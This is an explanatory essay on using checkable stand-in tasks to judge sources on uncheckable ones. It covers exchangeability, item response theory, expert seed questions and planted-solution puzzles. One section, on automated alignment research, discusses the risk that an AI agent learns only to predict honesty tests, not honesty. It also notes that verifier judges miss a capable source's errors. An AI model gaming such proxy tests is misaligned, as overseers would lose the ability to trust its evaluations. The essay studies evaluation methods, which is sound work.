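# Building checkable tasks that are as hard as uncheckable ones

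## Why checkable tasks must stand in for uncheckable ones

People often have to act on answers they cannot check in time, such as an engineer's estimate of the chance that a dam will fail, or a machine-written proof too long for anyone to read. To decide how far to trust the source, they can test it on questions whose answers they know or can work out, and assume that the score carries over to the uncheckable questions. The uncheckable questions are the *target tasks*. A *stand-in task* is a checkable task built or chosen to resemble them, and the correct answer the tester uses to mark it is its *ground truth*.

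Suppose a source gets 90 of 100 stand-in questions right and then answers 100 target questions. The tester can't infer from this score alone how many of the target answers are right. All of them could be wrong if, for instance, the source had seen the test answers beforehand and knew little else. The tester must also assume that the source is as likely to be right on the targets as on the stand-ins. This assumption is the *match*. If it holds, the best guess is that 90 of the target answers are right, though luck could put the number anywhere from the low eighties to the high nineties. A longer test narrows that range but doesn't improve the match, and the source's accuracy on the two sets can differ by fifty points however many stand-ins the tester uses.

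### Exchangeable questions

Statisticians call this premise exchangeability. Two groups of questions are *exchangeable*, for a given source, when knowing which group a question belongs to does not change the probability that the source is right on it. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1979) gives a formal definition. A set of *n* units, such as patients or questions, is exchangeable in a quantity X, such as recovery or a right answer, if the joint probability of X₁, X₂, … , Xₙ stays the same however you reorder them. A further unit belongs with them if the same holds for all *n* + 1. When *n* is large, the probability that the event happens in the new unit is then the frequency with which it happened in the old ones, which justifies going from "90 of 100" to "90 percent likely". Lindley and Novick complained that standard procedures concentrate on the data and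 tend to ignore the connection with the new case.

An example from Lindley and Novick shows why data alone cannot determine which old cases a new one belongs with. Forty patients get a treatment and forty do not. Half of the treated patients recover, against 40% of the untreated. But when the same patients are split by sex, the untreated do better by ten percentage points among both men and women, because the doctor gave the treatment mostly to men, who recover more often anyway. For a new patient, the sensible advice is to skip the treatment. Lindley and Novick then relabel the same numbers as the yields of two plant varieties, with tall and short plants replacing men and women. Now the pooled figure looks like the right guide to which variety to sow. A natural explanation is that a plant's variety can affect its height, whereas a treatment does not affect a patient's sex. The table is the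 same in both examples, so the choice of old cases depends on a judgement about how the cases came about.

A weaker condition is often enough. Suppose 80 of the 100 stand-ins were short questions, of which the source got 78 right, and 20 were long ones, of which it got 12 right. If 20 of every 100 targets are short and 80 are long, the stand-ins and targets are not exchangeable overall. They may still be exchangeable *given length*, meaning that a long target is no harder for this source than a long stand-in. The tester can then reweight by length, which gives 97.5% of 20 plus 60% of 80, or an expected 67.5 right answers per 100 targets, compared with 90 on the stand-ins. But somebody has to know that length was the feature to correct for, and that no other feature matters once length is fixed.

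### Hard for whom

People usually argue that stand-in tasks match their targets by saying the two are about equally difficult. *Difficulty* here means how likely a given solver is to fail a task, so it depends on both the task and the solver. The solver is easy to forget, partly because the standard mathematics of testing gives each question a single difficulty rating.

That mathematics is item response theory, which educational testers use to calibrate exams. Its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, puts solvers and questions on one scale:

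P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is one half. Each unit by which ability exceeds difficulty multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. Given a table of who got which question right, a statistician can estimate all the abilities and difficulties at once.

Suppose half of people solve task A and half solve task B. If the typical person's ability is set at 0, both tasks have difficulty 0. A machine solves A 95% of the time and B 20% of the time. Rearranging the formula shows that ability minus difficulty equals the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which for the machine is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 on A and ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39 on B. In this model the machine has the same ability on every task, so the gap of 4.33 units must come from the tasks. B is therefore 4.33 units harder than A for the machine but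 equally hard for people, and no single difficulty figure per task can fit both. A tester who uses A to stand in for B because people fail them equally often will report 95% for a kind of task that the machine gets right 20% of the time.

Gaps like this are common. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models, up to GPT-5, exam questions whose difficulty for students had already been measured. One set held 667 questions from the United States medical licensing examination, each tried by more than 300 medical students. Of the third that students found hardest, 70.4% were solved by more than 90% of the models, compared with 75.6% of the whole set, so the students' hardest questions were barely harder for the models than the set as a whole. The rank correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was 0.13 on the medical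 questions and 0.39 on school mathematics, where 1 would mean the same order. These correlations are low partly because questions that nearly every model solves cannot be ranked by their difficulty for models, but that still leaves student difficulty a poor guide for matching tasks.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, examined the same point with far more solvers. They fitted the Rasch formula to the recorded answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 language models on each of six question sets, then compared the fitted difficulties with the usual human measures, such as school grade, answer length and number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were near zero. The number of steps correlated with difficulty in one mathematics set (0.49) but not in another (−0.08). A more useful finding for a tester is that models from a family left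 out of the fitting did steadily worse as the fitted difficulty rose, so difficulty estimated from some models carries over, at least roughly, to others.

Even the wording of a question can change its difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the same items in English and in translation. On average over ten languages, translation significantly changed how difficult the models found 48.3% of school mathematics problems and 31.8% of general exam questions. Across both sets, the average shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points for a model that would otherwise have an even chance. A mathematics problem has the same answer in English and Swahili, and presumably requires the same reasoning, so a tester who matched questions on content alone would have missed the difference.

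Li and colleagues found that asking the source which questions it finds hard works, on average, only slightly better than guessing. They checked whether a model rated the questions it got wrong as harder than those it got right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average score was 0.56, and the highest was GPT-5's 0.73 on a reading test.

### Solving, checking and catching mistakes

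A task is a target because its answer is hard to check. Its stand-in must be as hard for the source to solve, but can be much easier to check. Stand-ins therefore depend on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Factoring a large number is the textbook example, since finding the factors can take enormous effort but checking them takes one multiplication. A problem with this property has a *generator-verifier gap*.

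For language models, the gap also exists outside such tidy cases, though it is narrower. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports an experiment in which three models checked their own solutions to hard open-ended mathematics problems, while human annotators marked every step. With few exceptions, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that approved every step would get the same figure on both measures, so the baseline that the models usually beat was a low one.

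Judging a whole answer is a different task from catching a mistake in it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge each other's solutions to problems with known answers. As the problems got harder, the judges accepted right answers less often. Their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty, but they accepted wrong answers more often when the solver was stronger. Once someone has pointed out a specific mistake, confirming it is easier still. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested one model on solutions to research-level mathematics problems. On the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.68 at deciding whether a whole solution was valid and 0.90 at deciding whether one named error was real and fatal. Someone still has to find the error first, and that may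 be most of the work.

The effort needed to check an answer can vary even between wrong answers to the same question. In a logic puzzle about which pet the Dane owns, a single clue may rule out "the dog", while ruling out another wrong answer requires combining several clues. For this reason, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) treats the effort of checking as a property of the claim rather than the task.

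The ground truth for a stand-in task should not come from a judge who reads the source's answer and looks for faults. A more capable source makes mistakes that such a judge is more likely to miss, and the missed mistakes inflate its score. A checkable task may also be easier for an AI system than an uncheckable one that would otherwise be just as hard, because developers train these systems heavily on tasks that a program can mark.

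### Equal failure rates with different causes

Even when a checkable task matches an uncheckable one in how often the right kind of solver fails, the match can be fragile. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built fifteen office tasks that depended on private conventions, such as the overhead rate a firm adds when costing a product from its parts list. They wrote each task's conventions into a file of a few kilobytes. Then they ran an AI agent (a language model that works with files and tools, here Claude Opus 4.8) on each task five times with the file and five times without it, using byte-identical instructions. They told the agent to follow common practice if it found no specification, so it would give a confident answer with or without the file.

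The agent passed 0 of 75 runs without the file and 51 of 75 (68%) with it. At least on the parts-list task, the improvement depended on the file's content, not just its presence. When Tian and colleagues changed three of the conventions to plausible wrong ones (for example, an overhead rate of 15% instead of 12%), the agent again failed all five runs.

The average hides the differences between tasks, which matter most for choosing stand-ins. Three of the fifteen tasks stayed at a zero pass rate even with the file. Without the files, the agent failed all five runs of both the parts-list task and a task on inventory accounts. With them, it passed the parts-list task every time but still never passed the inventory task. If someone had used one task as a stand-in for the other because their failure rates were equal, the two would have stopped matching once the agent had the files.

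A second agent, built on the model Qwen3.6-Plus, failed for a different reason. Even with the file, it passed none of its runs on the parts-list task or a contract-scoring task. Tian and colleagues then pasted the conventions and the data into an ordinary conversation, ten times for each task, and the model recited every convention correctly and got every answer right. So it knew the conventions and could do the calculations, and it probably failed at finding files, using tools or formatting the output. The samples are small, and no passes in five runs is compatible with a true pass rate as high as 43%. Tian and colleagues also say they have shown that success depends on the file, but have not isolated knowledge from every other skill. Still, the difference between 0 of 75 and 51 of 75 is too large to be luck.

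Strictly, stand-ins match targets if the source fails on both at the same rate, whatever the causes. The causes still matter because the tester never observes the failure rate on the targets and has to infer it from some resemblance between the two sets of tasks. If the source fails on both for the same reason, a new tool or a better model should change both scores together. If the reasons differ, equal scores at one moment are a coincidence. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises test writers to avoid tasks that are hard only because they withhold a hint the solver needed. This is sound advice for a general test of skill, but stand-ins need an exception. Some target tasks are hard because nobody has told the solver something, and a fair stand-in for those would have to withhold something too.

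### The dilemma

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, examine the plan to have AI agents do the research meant to keep later, more powerful AI systems safe. Much of that research consists of tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much laboratory experiments reveal about what a system will do once it is in use. In many sciences, repeated trials eventually expose bad judgements of this kind, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that here the first one could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

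Since people cannot reliably mark such work, they cannot train agents on it directly. One alternative is to train them on a related task that people can mark. Bowkis and colleagues call the original task the *true task* and the markable one the *training proxy*. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that learns to predict those results may well have gained a good understanding of what drives a model's behaviour, but it may have learned only how models behave in those tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, skill at predicting their results is of little use.

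Nobody can directly measure which of these has happened, because that would require marking the true task. The same problem arises when the aim is to test a source rather than train it. Stand-ins are needed only when nobody can mark the target tasks, and in those cases nobody can compare the two scores, so it remains an assumption that they match. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either come to understand generalisation well enough to predict when skill at one task carries over to another, or get better at evaluating the true task itself, but neither approach is finished. Indirect arguments can also support a match, though they vary considerably in strength. Some answers that were unavailable when people needed them turn up later, and a tester can then check how the source did. This helps a little, but applying that record to today's targets still requires assuming that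 they resemble the old ones.

For experiments on these questions, Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of stand-in. The first, known as sandwiching, uses tasks that a specialist can supervise easily and a non-specialist cannot. The non-specialist supervises the task as anyone would have to supervise an uncheckable one, and the specialist supplies the ground truth. The second uses research that people completed after the agent's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data contains nothing. Such research involves many judgement calls whose outcomes are now known, and the agent cannot have read about them. Testing older models, which have earlier cutoffs, makes more research usable. Both approaches are limited because questions that an expert can settle, or that a research team has already answered, may for that very reason differ from questions that nobody can settle.

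Testers have built stand-ins in four ways. They can plant a solution by choosing the answer first and constructing the problem around it, so that they know the answer and everyone else has to search for it. They can use a held-out answer, which they know but nobody had published by the time the source was trained or tested. They can ask experts to write questions that the experts can mark and that able people from other fields mostly get wrong. Or they can choose problems whose answers are quick to check, including unsolved problems, so that a person or a program can test any proposed answer without anyone knowing the right one in advance.

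## Known-answer questions in expert elicitation

Engineers, volcanologists and public-health officials often need numbers that nobody can measure in time, so they ask a panel of experts for estimates. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out a way to test such panels in a 1991 book. The analyst mixes the target questions with *seed questions*, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. The analyst then weights each expert's answers to the target questions according to how well that expert did on the seed questions. Cooke called this the Classical Model because the scoring borrows from classical hypothesis testing.

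Cooke and Goossens argue in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* that seeds should exist wherever it makes sense to consult experts. Panels are useful for quantities that people cannot measure in practice but that existing theories and measurements bear on. This excludes the speed of light, which physicists have already measured, and the character of a god, on which nobody has scientific expertise. A substance's toxicity to humans can qualify, since researchers won't poison people to measure it but may have toxicity measurements for other species. Questions about those measurements can serve as seeds, though somebody still has to judge whether they resemble the targets closely enough.

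### From seed answers to weights

For every question, seed or target, an expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These numbers create four intervals, and if the expert's probabilities are right, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. One question is very little evidence of whether the probabilities are right, but with many seeds the analyst can count how many true values landed in each interval.

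Call the stated probabilities p₁ to p₄, the observed fractions s₁ to s₄, and the number of seeds N. The calibration statistic is

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The statistic is zero when the fractions equal the stated probabilities, and it grows as the differences between them increase. If the true values land in the intervals independently and with the stated probabilities, the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom when N is large. The expert's *calibration score* is the probability that a draw from this distribution is at least as large as the observed statistic. A score near 1 means the observed fractions fit the expert's probabilities well, and a score below 0.05 is conventionally considered poor.

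Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. One true value falls below the expert's low value, four between the low value and the median, four between the median and the high value, and one above the high value. The statistic is 20 × [0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89, which gives a score of 0.83. This is the highest score possible with ten seeds, because ten true values cannot split exactly 5%/45%/45%/5%. An expert whose ranges contain all ten true values, five on each side of the median, scores 0.55, because 90% ranges should miss about one true value in ten.

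Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, compare the expert who scored 0.83 with another who gives the same ranges but whose medians exactly match the true values on four questions. The method counts a true value equal to the median as below it, so the counts become one, six, two and one, and the score drops to 0.39 for seemingly better answers. Hanea and Nane therefore advise against reading much into differences between good scores. They also show that the chi-square approximation is poor with ten seeds. A serious failure still stands out. An expert with three true values below their ranges, three above, and two in each middle interval gets a statistic of 15.0 and a score of about 0.002.

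Experts could get good calibration scores by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also computes an *information score*, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with the spread of the whole panel's answers. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the panel's combined answers the best score on the seeds. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does, because it can differ between experts by a factor of thousands, while information differs much less.

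Say the experts with calibration scores of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.002 have information scores of 1, 1.5 and 3. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.83, 0.59 and 0.006. If the cut-off excludes the third expert, who is overconfident, the other two get 59% and 41% of the weight. If the first then answers a target question by giving a 10% chance that a dam will leak faster than some limit, and the second gives 30%, the panel's combined answer is about 18%.

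The analyst relies on the match between seed and target questions in two ways. The weights make sense if the experts who did better on the seeds also do better on the targets. Taking the combined ranges at face value also requires the panel to be about as well calibrated on the targets as on the seeds.

### Choosing seeds that resemble the targets

Hanea and Nane classify seeds by whether they come from the same field as the targets or an adjacent one, and by whether they require predictions or concern past data the experts have not seen. Their first choice is predictions from the same field, and their last is past data from an adjacent field. In practice, analysts mostly use past data from the same field or predictions from an adjacent one.

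In one of their examples, a panel meets in November 2019 to estimate what share of European children will be unvaccinated in 2030. The seed questions are about the shares for 2015 to 2018, which the World Health Organization will publish the following month. In another example, the target questions are about a parasite that is new to a species of oyster, so no data exist on the two together. The analysts therefore use seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster species and about a related parasite in the same species.

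The form of the question matters as well as its subject. Hanea and Nane want seeds and targets in exactly the same format. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities vary together. They also warn against seeds that only test memory, since the targets require reasoning about several uncertainties at once. According to Cooke and Goossens, performance on almanac questions (general facts anyone could look up) does not predict how well experts do in their own fields.

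Seed questions can fail even when they are on the right subject. In a study of space debris, the target questions were about the flow of debris over the next ten years, and the seed questions were about how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens count these seeds as an unsuccessful choice because the experts had no relevant knowledge to apply to them.

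A study of Dutch dikes came closer. Its seeds were ratios of predicted to measured water levels about 2 metres above a baseline, and its targets were the same ratios at more than 3.5 metres. The seeds and targets matched in subject, quantity and format but differed in water height, and very high water was the reason for consulting experts.

### What the Delft panels show

By 2008 Cooke and Goossens had collected data from 45 panels with 521 experts, on subjects from nuclear accidents to chicken processing. Individual experts generally do badly. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reports that in 49 later studies, only 133 of 516 experts had calibration scores above 0.05, although most panels contained at least one such expert.

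Weighting helps, at least on the seeds themselves. In 27 of the 45 older panels, the weighted combination scored higher than both the best expert and an equally weighted average. In another 15, all the weight went to the best expert, so the combination and that expert scored the same. This comparison favours the weighted combination, because the analysts used the same seeds to set the weights and to judge them.

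In one real-estate study, three portfolio managers and two risk analysts estimated 16 office-rent indices for Dutch cities, which were the seeds, and the rents of 15 properties that an investment firm managed, which were the targets. A year later the researchers collected the actual rents, so they could check the targets too. On the 16 seeds alone, the weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.33 and the equal-weight average 0.06. On all 31 quantities together, the scores were 0.82 and 0.005, so adding the targets widened the gap. But the 0.82 includes the seeds, and the equal-weight medians were a little closer to the true values. This is encouraging evidence that calibration carried over from the seeds to the targets, though it comes from one panel of five people.

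Another panel estimated the next opening price of the Amsterdam stock exchange at each day's close, so the seed questions were the target questions themselves. The weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.95, but the experts still could not predict the opening price better than a historical average could. Their ranges accurately reflected how little anyone knew about the price.

### Holding seeds back

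Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the weights on questions that were not used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest, and scored the new weighted combination on the removed question. The weighted combination beat a simple average in 9 of 14 studies, which luck could easily explain.

Cooke replies, in the interview *Building on Foundations* (2021), that this procedure is biased against weighting. With so few seeds, removing one can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of two or three. Removing a seed that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's score and weight, and the analyst then tests the combination on that same seed. Repeating this for every seed puts too much weight on the wrong expert each time.

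Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split of the seeds instead of relying on single omissions. They set the weights on each subset and scored the result on the remaining seeds. Fifteen seeds give 32,766 splits. By Cooke's account, weighting did better in 72% of the 62 studies then available. Researchers later settled on using 80% of the seeds to set the weights. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight for the weights and keep two for the test. Averaging over such splits, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi found that weighting did better in 42 of 49 studies.

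That is a strong result, but the gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-back seeds, the weighted combination had a lower mean calibration score than the simple average (0.43 versus 0.54). For an analyst who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth as often as stated, the headline figure overstates the case for weighting.

Most of this evidence also comes from Cooke and his collaborators. Other researchers wrote their own cross-validation programs and got less favourable results. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) attributes those results partly to errors. For one groundwater study, a rival paper gave the weighted combination a combined score of 0.95, against 2.11 in the Delft database. Such a large disagreement over the same published data suggests faulty code somewhere. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical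 Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020), a rare comparison with a different method, found that a structured group discussion did better than the Classical Model in planning one clinical trial.

Critics also object that ten seeds are too few. Williams and colleagues cite Clemen's view that the method probably needs more than ten, and another estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 when experts have a full day to work through up to 35 targets. One defence of short tests is that analysts rarely need to detect small differences. The best and worst calibration scores within a panel generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, and ten seeds are enough to tell a very bad expert from a decent one.

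Seed questions are often not enough to settle which experts get the weight. In the real-estate study, dropping any one of eight particular seeds changed the combined answer by about as much as the experts differed among themselves. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi describe a more extreme case, a panel of 20 experts on melting ice sheets with 16 seeds. They calculated the experts' weights separately from every possible group of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight in at least one group, and seven of those eight had a weight of 0 in some groups and 1 in others. They conclude that cross-validation supports the weighting method but not any particular set of weights.

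They also tested whether the high scorers were just lucky. For each study, they shuffled the answers to each seed among the panel's members a thousand times to create imaginary experts with no lasting skill. If the real differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should land in the top 5% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, so some experts do better across a study's seeds for reasons other than chance. Shuffling or splitting the seeds cannot show whether those experts also do better on the targets, and Cooke and Goossens expect that question to remain open for some time.

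### When the seeds depend on one another

One of the nuclear-safety panels estimated how fast radioactive particles settle on surfaces. The simple average of its experts' estimates scored 0.001 for calibration, because 13 of the 14 true values fell above its median. These might be 13 separate failures, or one failure counted 13 times if something the experts had not foreseen raised all the measurements together.

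Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examines the chi-square calculation's assumption that each seed is a separate piece of evidence. Cooke has defended independence as something the client wants, because a good expert should not need to learn from one answer to give the next. Calleo objects that even an ideal expert's errors can be correlated. To keep seeds relevant, analysts usually take them from the same measurement campaign as the targets, so the seeds are often the same quantity measured in several regions or years. In a panel on political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in 2016 in eight regions of the world. A worldwide surge that year would have put many of the true values above an expert's medians, even if each of the expert's probabilities had been reasonable given what was known.

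Calleo simulated experts who were perfectly calibrated on each question individually, and counted how many scored below 0.05. With independent seeds, the share was between 3% and 6%, close to the expected 5%. Under the strongest dependence he tried, it was 14% with ten seeds, 25% with 20 and 68% with 100. The 45 published studies he examined had between 7 and 21 seeds, so the 100-seed result is mainly relevant to longer tests than those in current use. More seeds make the problem worse because the statistic is multiplied by N, which treats each seed as independent evidence.

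The remedy is to replace N with an *effective number* of seeds, the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. In the simulation with 100 seeds, the effective number was about 13. If every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, the effective number cannot exceed about 15, however many seeds are used.

The same thing happens in a test with right-or-wrong marking. Survey statisticians have long corrected for it by dividing the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. A test of 100 questions in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, is equivalent to 100/3.7, or about 27, independent questions. The uncertainty in the score is nearly twice what the tester would calculate by treating all 100 questions as independent.

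For three published panels, Calleo estimated the dependence from how similar an expert's errors were on seed questions that shared a region, period or type of quantity.

| Panel | Seeds | Effective number | Range under other assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 21 | about 11 | 8 to 15 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 18 | about 13 | 10 to 15 |
| Oil and growth | 20 | about 11 | 8 to 14 |

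The ranges are wide because each panel had only one set of true values. If most of them lie above an expert's medians, the expert may habitually guess low, or the whole set may have come out unusually high, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. Calleo had to limit how far the dependence could extend across the seeds, and the estimate reached that limit in all three panels. Outside data, such as a long record of the same quantities, would help more than a better formula.

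The correction matters most for borderline experts. It raised one terrorism panel member's calibration score from 0.015 to 0.079, though the corrected score ranged from 0.017 to 0.145 under other assumptions. On the political-violence panel, all 15 scored experts started below 0.001, and nearly all stayed far below 0.05 after the correction. In Calleo's simulations, corrected weights did about as well on new questions as the original ones or slightly worse, because the original scores, though too harsh, still penalized the really miscalibrated experts most.

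Dependence also weakens the cross-validation results. When an analyst splits related seeds at random, the same surprise affects both halves. An expert who happened to anticipate a violent 2016 does well both on the seeds that set the weights and on the seeds that test them, which looks like lasting skill. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds on the same side of the split. Nobody has rerun the 49 studies that way, so the 42 wins probably overstate how well the weights carry over to questions of a different origin.

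The closer an analyst keeps the seeds to the targets, the more the seeds tend to resemble one another, and the less each one adds. How much this matters depends on the targets. If the surprise that moved the seeds also moves the targets, an expert it misled on the seeds will probably be wrong on the targets too, so the poor score is relevant even though it reflects a single error. If the targets concern another decade, the score mostly reflects how the expert handled one past event. Calleo's simulated targets were like this second case, because he drew them separately from the seeds.

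Analysts can ease the conflict by taking seeds from several measurement campaigns within the experts' field, which gives up some resemblance but provides more independent evidence. Hanea and Nane also want seeds to be as diverse as possible. Calleo adds that analysts should record the region, period and quantity behind each seed, and report the effective number of seeds alongside the actual number. In the dike study, many of the 47 true values were repeated readings from the same measuring stations, so the analysts adjusted by hand and scored the experts as if there had been ten.

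## Puzzles with a solution hidden in them

Existing measurements limit how many seed questions an expert panel can have. People who test puzzle-solving programs can make as many puzzles as they like and plant a solution in each, but building a puzzle around an answer can make the answer easier to find.

### Solvers that come back with nothing

In a 3-SAT puzzle, the solver has to set n variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause contains three conditions, called *literals*, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and at least one of them has to hold. To make a random puzzle, a program picks three variables for each clause and tosses a coin for each variable to decide whether its literal requires true or false. In another puzzle, graph colouring, the solver has to give each point in a network one of q colours so that no two linked points have the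 same colour.

Large random 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable nearly always have a solution, and those with more almost never do. The puzzles that take solvers longest are near this threshold.

Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, but a solver may not find one. Many good solvers search by trial and improvement, such as WalkSAT, which starts from random values and keeps changing single variables to repair the clauses that fail. A program like this can find a solution but can't prove that none exists, so when it finds nothing near the threshold, a tester can't tell whether it failed or the puzzle was impossible. Other programs can determine whether a solution exists, but the time they need grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Testers therefore want large puzzles with a planted solution that are as hard as the random puzzles they stand in for.

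### How naive planting gives the answer away

A literal *agrees* with the hidden assignment if the assignment makes it true. Three coin tosses give eight possible patterns for a clause. The simplest generator excludes the pattern in which all three literals disagree and uses the other seven equally often. The eight patterns contain 24 literals, of which 12 agree. Excluding one pattern removes three literals that disagree, so 12 of the remaining 21 agree, which is 4/7 instead of 1/2.

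A solver can exploit this by counting. If most of the clauses that mention A are satisfied when A is true, the solver sets A to true. At six clauses per variable, the average variable appears 18 times, which is enough for counting to give the hidden value about 73% of the time. With 100 appearances, this rises to about 93%.

Barthel, Hartmann and colleagues found in *Hiding solutions in random satisfiability problems* that WalkSAT's longest running times on naively planted puzzles grew only as the number of variables to the power 1.58, and that it could handle 10,000 variables. On random puzzles near the threshold, its running time grows exponentially. A tester who used naively planted puzzles in place of these random ones would greatly overrate WalkSAT.

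*Hiding Satisfying Assignments* (2004) describes one repair, which is to hide an assignment together with its exact opposite so that the two biases cancel. WalkSAT still solves these puzzles in polynomial time (a time that grows as a fixed power of n), because once a few variables match one of the hidden assignments, neighbouring variables start to match it too.

*Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively* (Jia, Moore and Strain, 2005) keeps a single hidden assignment but changes how often each pattern appears. A pattern with t literals that agree with the hidden assignment gets a probability proportional to qᵗ, so patterns with more agreeing literals become rarer when q is below 1. At q = 0.618, half of all literals agree, and counting them gives no information about the hidden assignment. One literal agrees in about 57% of clauses, two in 35% and all three in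 7%, compared with 43%, 43% and 14% under naive planting. With an even smaller q, most literals disagree with the hidden assignment, so counting leads the solver away from it.

Jia and colleagues tested three kinds of solver on the balanced puzzles. The puzzles were about as hard as unplanted ones for a systematic search program, and WalkSAT needed exponential time to solve them. Survey propagation, a solver based on statistical physics, failed beyond 4.25 clauses per variable, as it does on random puzzles, although it had solved naively planted puzzles up to 5.6. The balanced puzzles seemed to match unplanted ones well on these tests, but the match later failed for a fourth kind of solver.

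### Planting without changing the puzzles

A tester can check whether planting changes the puzzles at all, instead of trying one solver after another. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2009) calls planting *quiet* when the planted puzzles have the same properties as random ones, apart from the planted solution. Its main example is graph colouring. The generator gives every point a random colour, then adds random links between points of different colours. All colours play the same role, so no point's surroundings favour one colour over another, and the bias of naive 3-SAT planting does not arise.

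A short calculation relates planted graphs to random ones. Let T be the number of graphs with a given number of points and links, and let S be the number of colourings of those points that use each colour equally often. By symmetry, each of these colourings fits the same number of graphs, C. Let Z(G) be the number of these colourings that fit graph G.

The generator picks one of the S colourings and then one of the C graphs that it fits, so each fitting pair comes up with probability 1/(SC). Graph G belongs to Z(G) such pairs, so planting produces it with probability Z(G)/(SC). A random draw produces it with probability 1/T. There are SC fitting pairs in all, so the average of Z over the T graphs, written E[Z], is SC/T. Putting these together gives

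P_planted(G) = P_random(G) × Z(G) / E[Z]

Planting therefore produces each graph with probability proportional to its number of solutions. If nearly all graphs have about the same number, this differs little from drawing a graph at random. But suppose 999 graphs in 1,000 have 1,000 solutions each and the other has a million. The average is 1,999, so planting produces the rare kind 1,000,000/1,999, or about 500, times as often as a random draw would, and about half of all planted graphs are of that kind.

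The same formula holds for naive 3-SAT planting, since every assignment fits the same number of puzzles, but here Z varies enormously. If the literals of many variables happen to be skewed towards positive or negative, the puzzle has far more solutions than usual. Naive planting is more likely to produce these skewed puzzles, which is another way to describe the 4/7 bias.

Zdeborová and Krzakala (2009), in *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, state a condition for quiet planting, which they trace to earlier work by Dimitris Achlioptas and Amin Coja-Oghlan. The difference between log E[Z] and E[log Z] must grow more slowly than n, and large departures of log Z from its average must be exponentially rare. For nearly all puzzles, Z/E[Z] then stays below e^(εn) for any small ε, so planting can multiply the probability of an event by at most about that much. An event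 with probability e^(−cn) stays rare if ε is smaller than c. Mathematicians often prove the stronger condition that E[Z²] is at most a constant times E[Z]².

### Where planted and random puzzles part

Krzakala and Zdeborová studied how colouring puzzles change as the average number of links per point, c, increases. When c is low, nearly all solutions form one large cluster. Beyond a first threshold, they split into exponentially many clusters, one of which contains the planted solution, and planted and random graphs still have the same typical properties. Beyond the *condensation* threshold, the planted cluster contains more solutions than all the others together, and planting is no longer quiet in the strict sense. At a still higher c, random graphs no longer have solutions, and the only solutions in planted graphs are those in the planted cluster.

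The last threshold is at c = (q − 1)², or 16 for five colours. Above it, the planted cluster is easy to find with *belief propagation*, an algorithm in which each point repeatedly updates the probabilities of its own colours from those of its neighbours. Below it, the algorithm ends up giving every colour the same probability, which gives no information about the answer.

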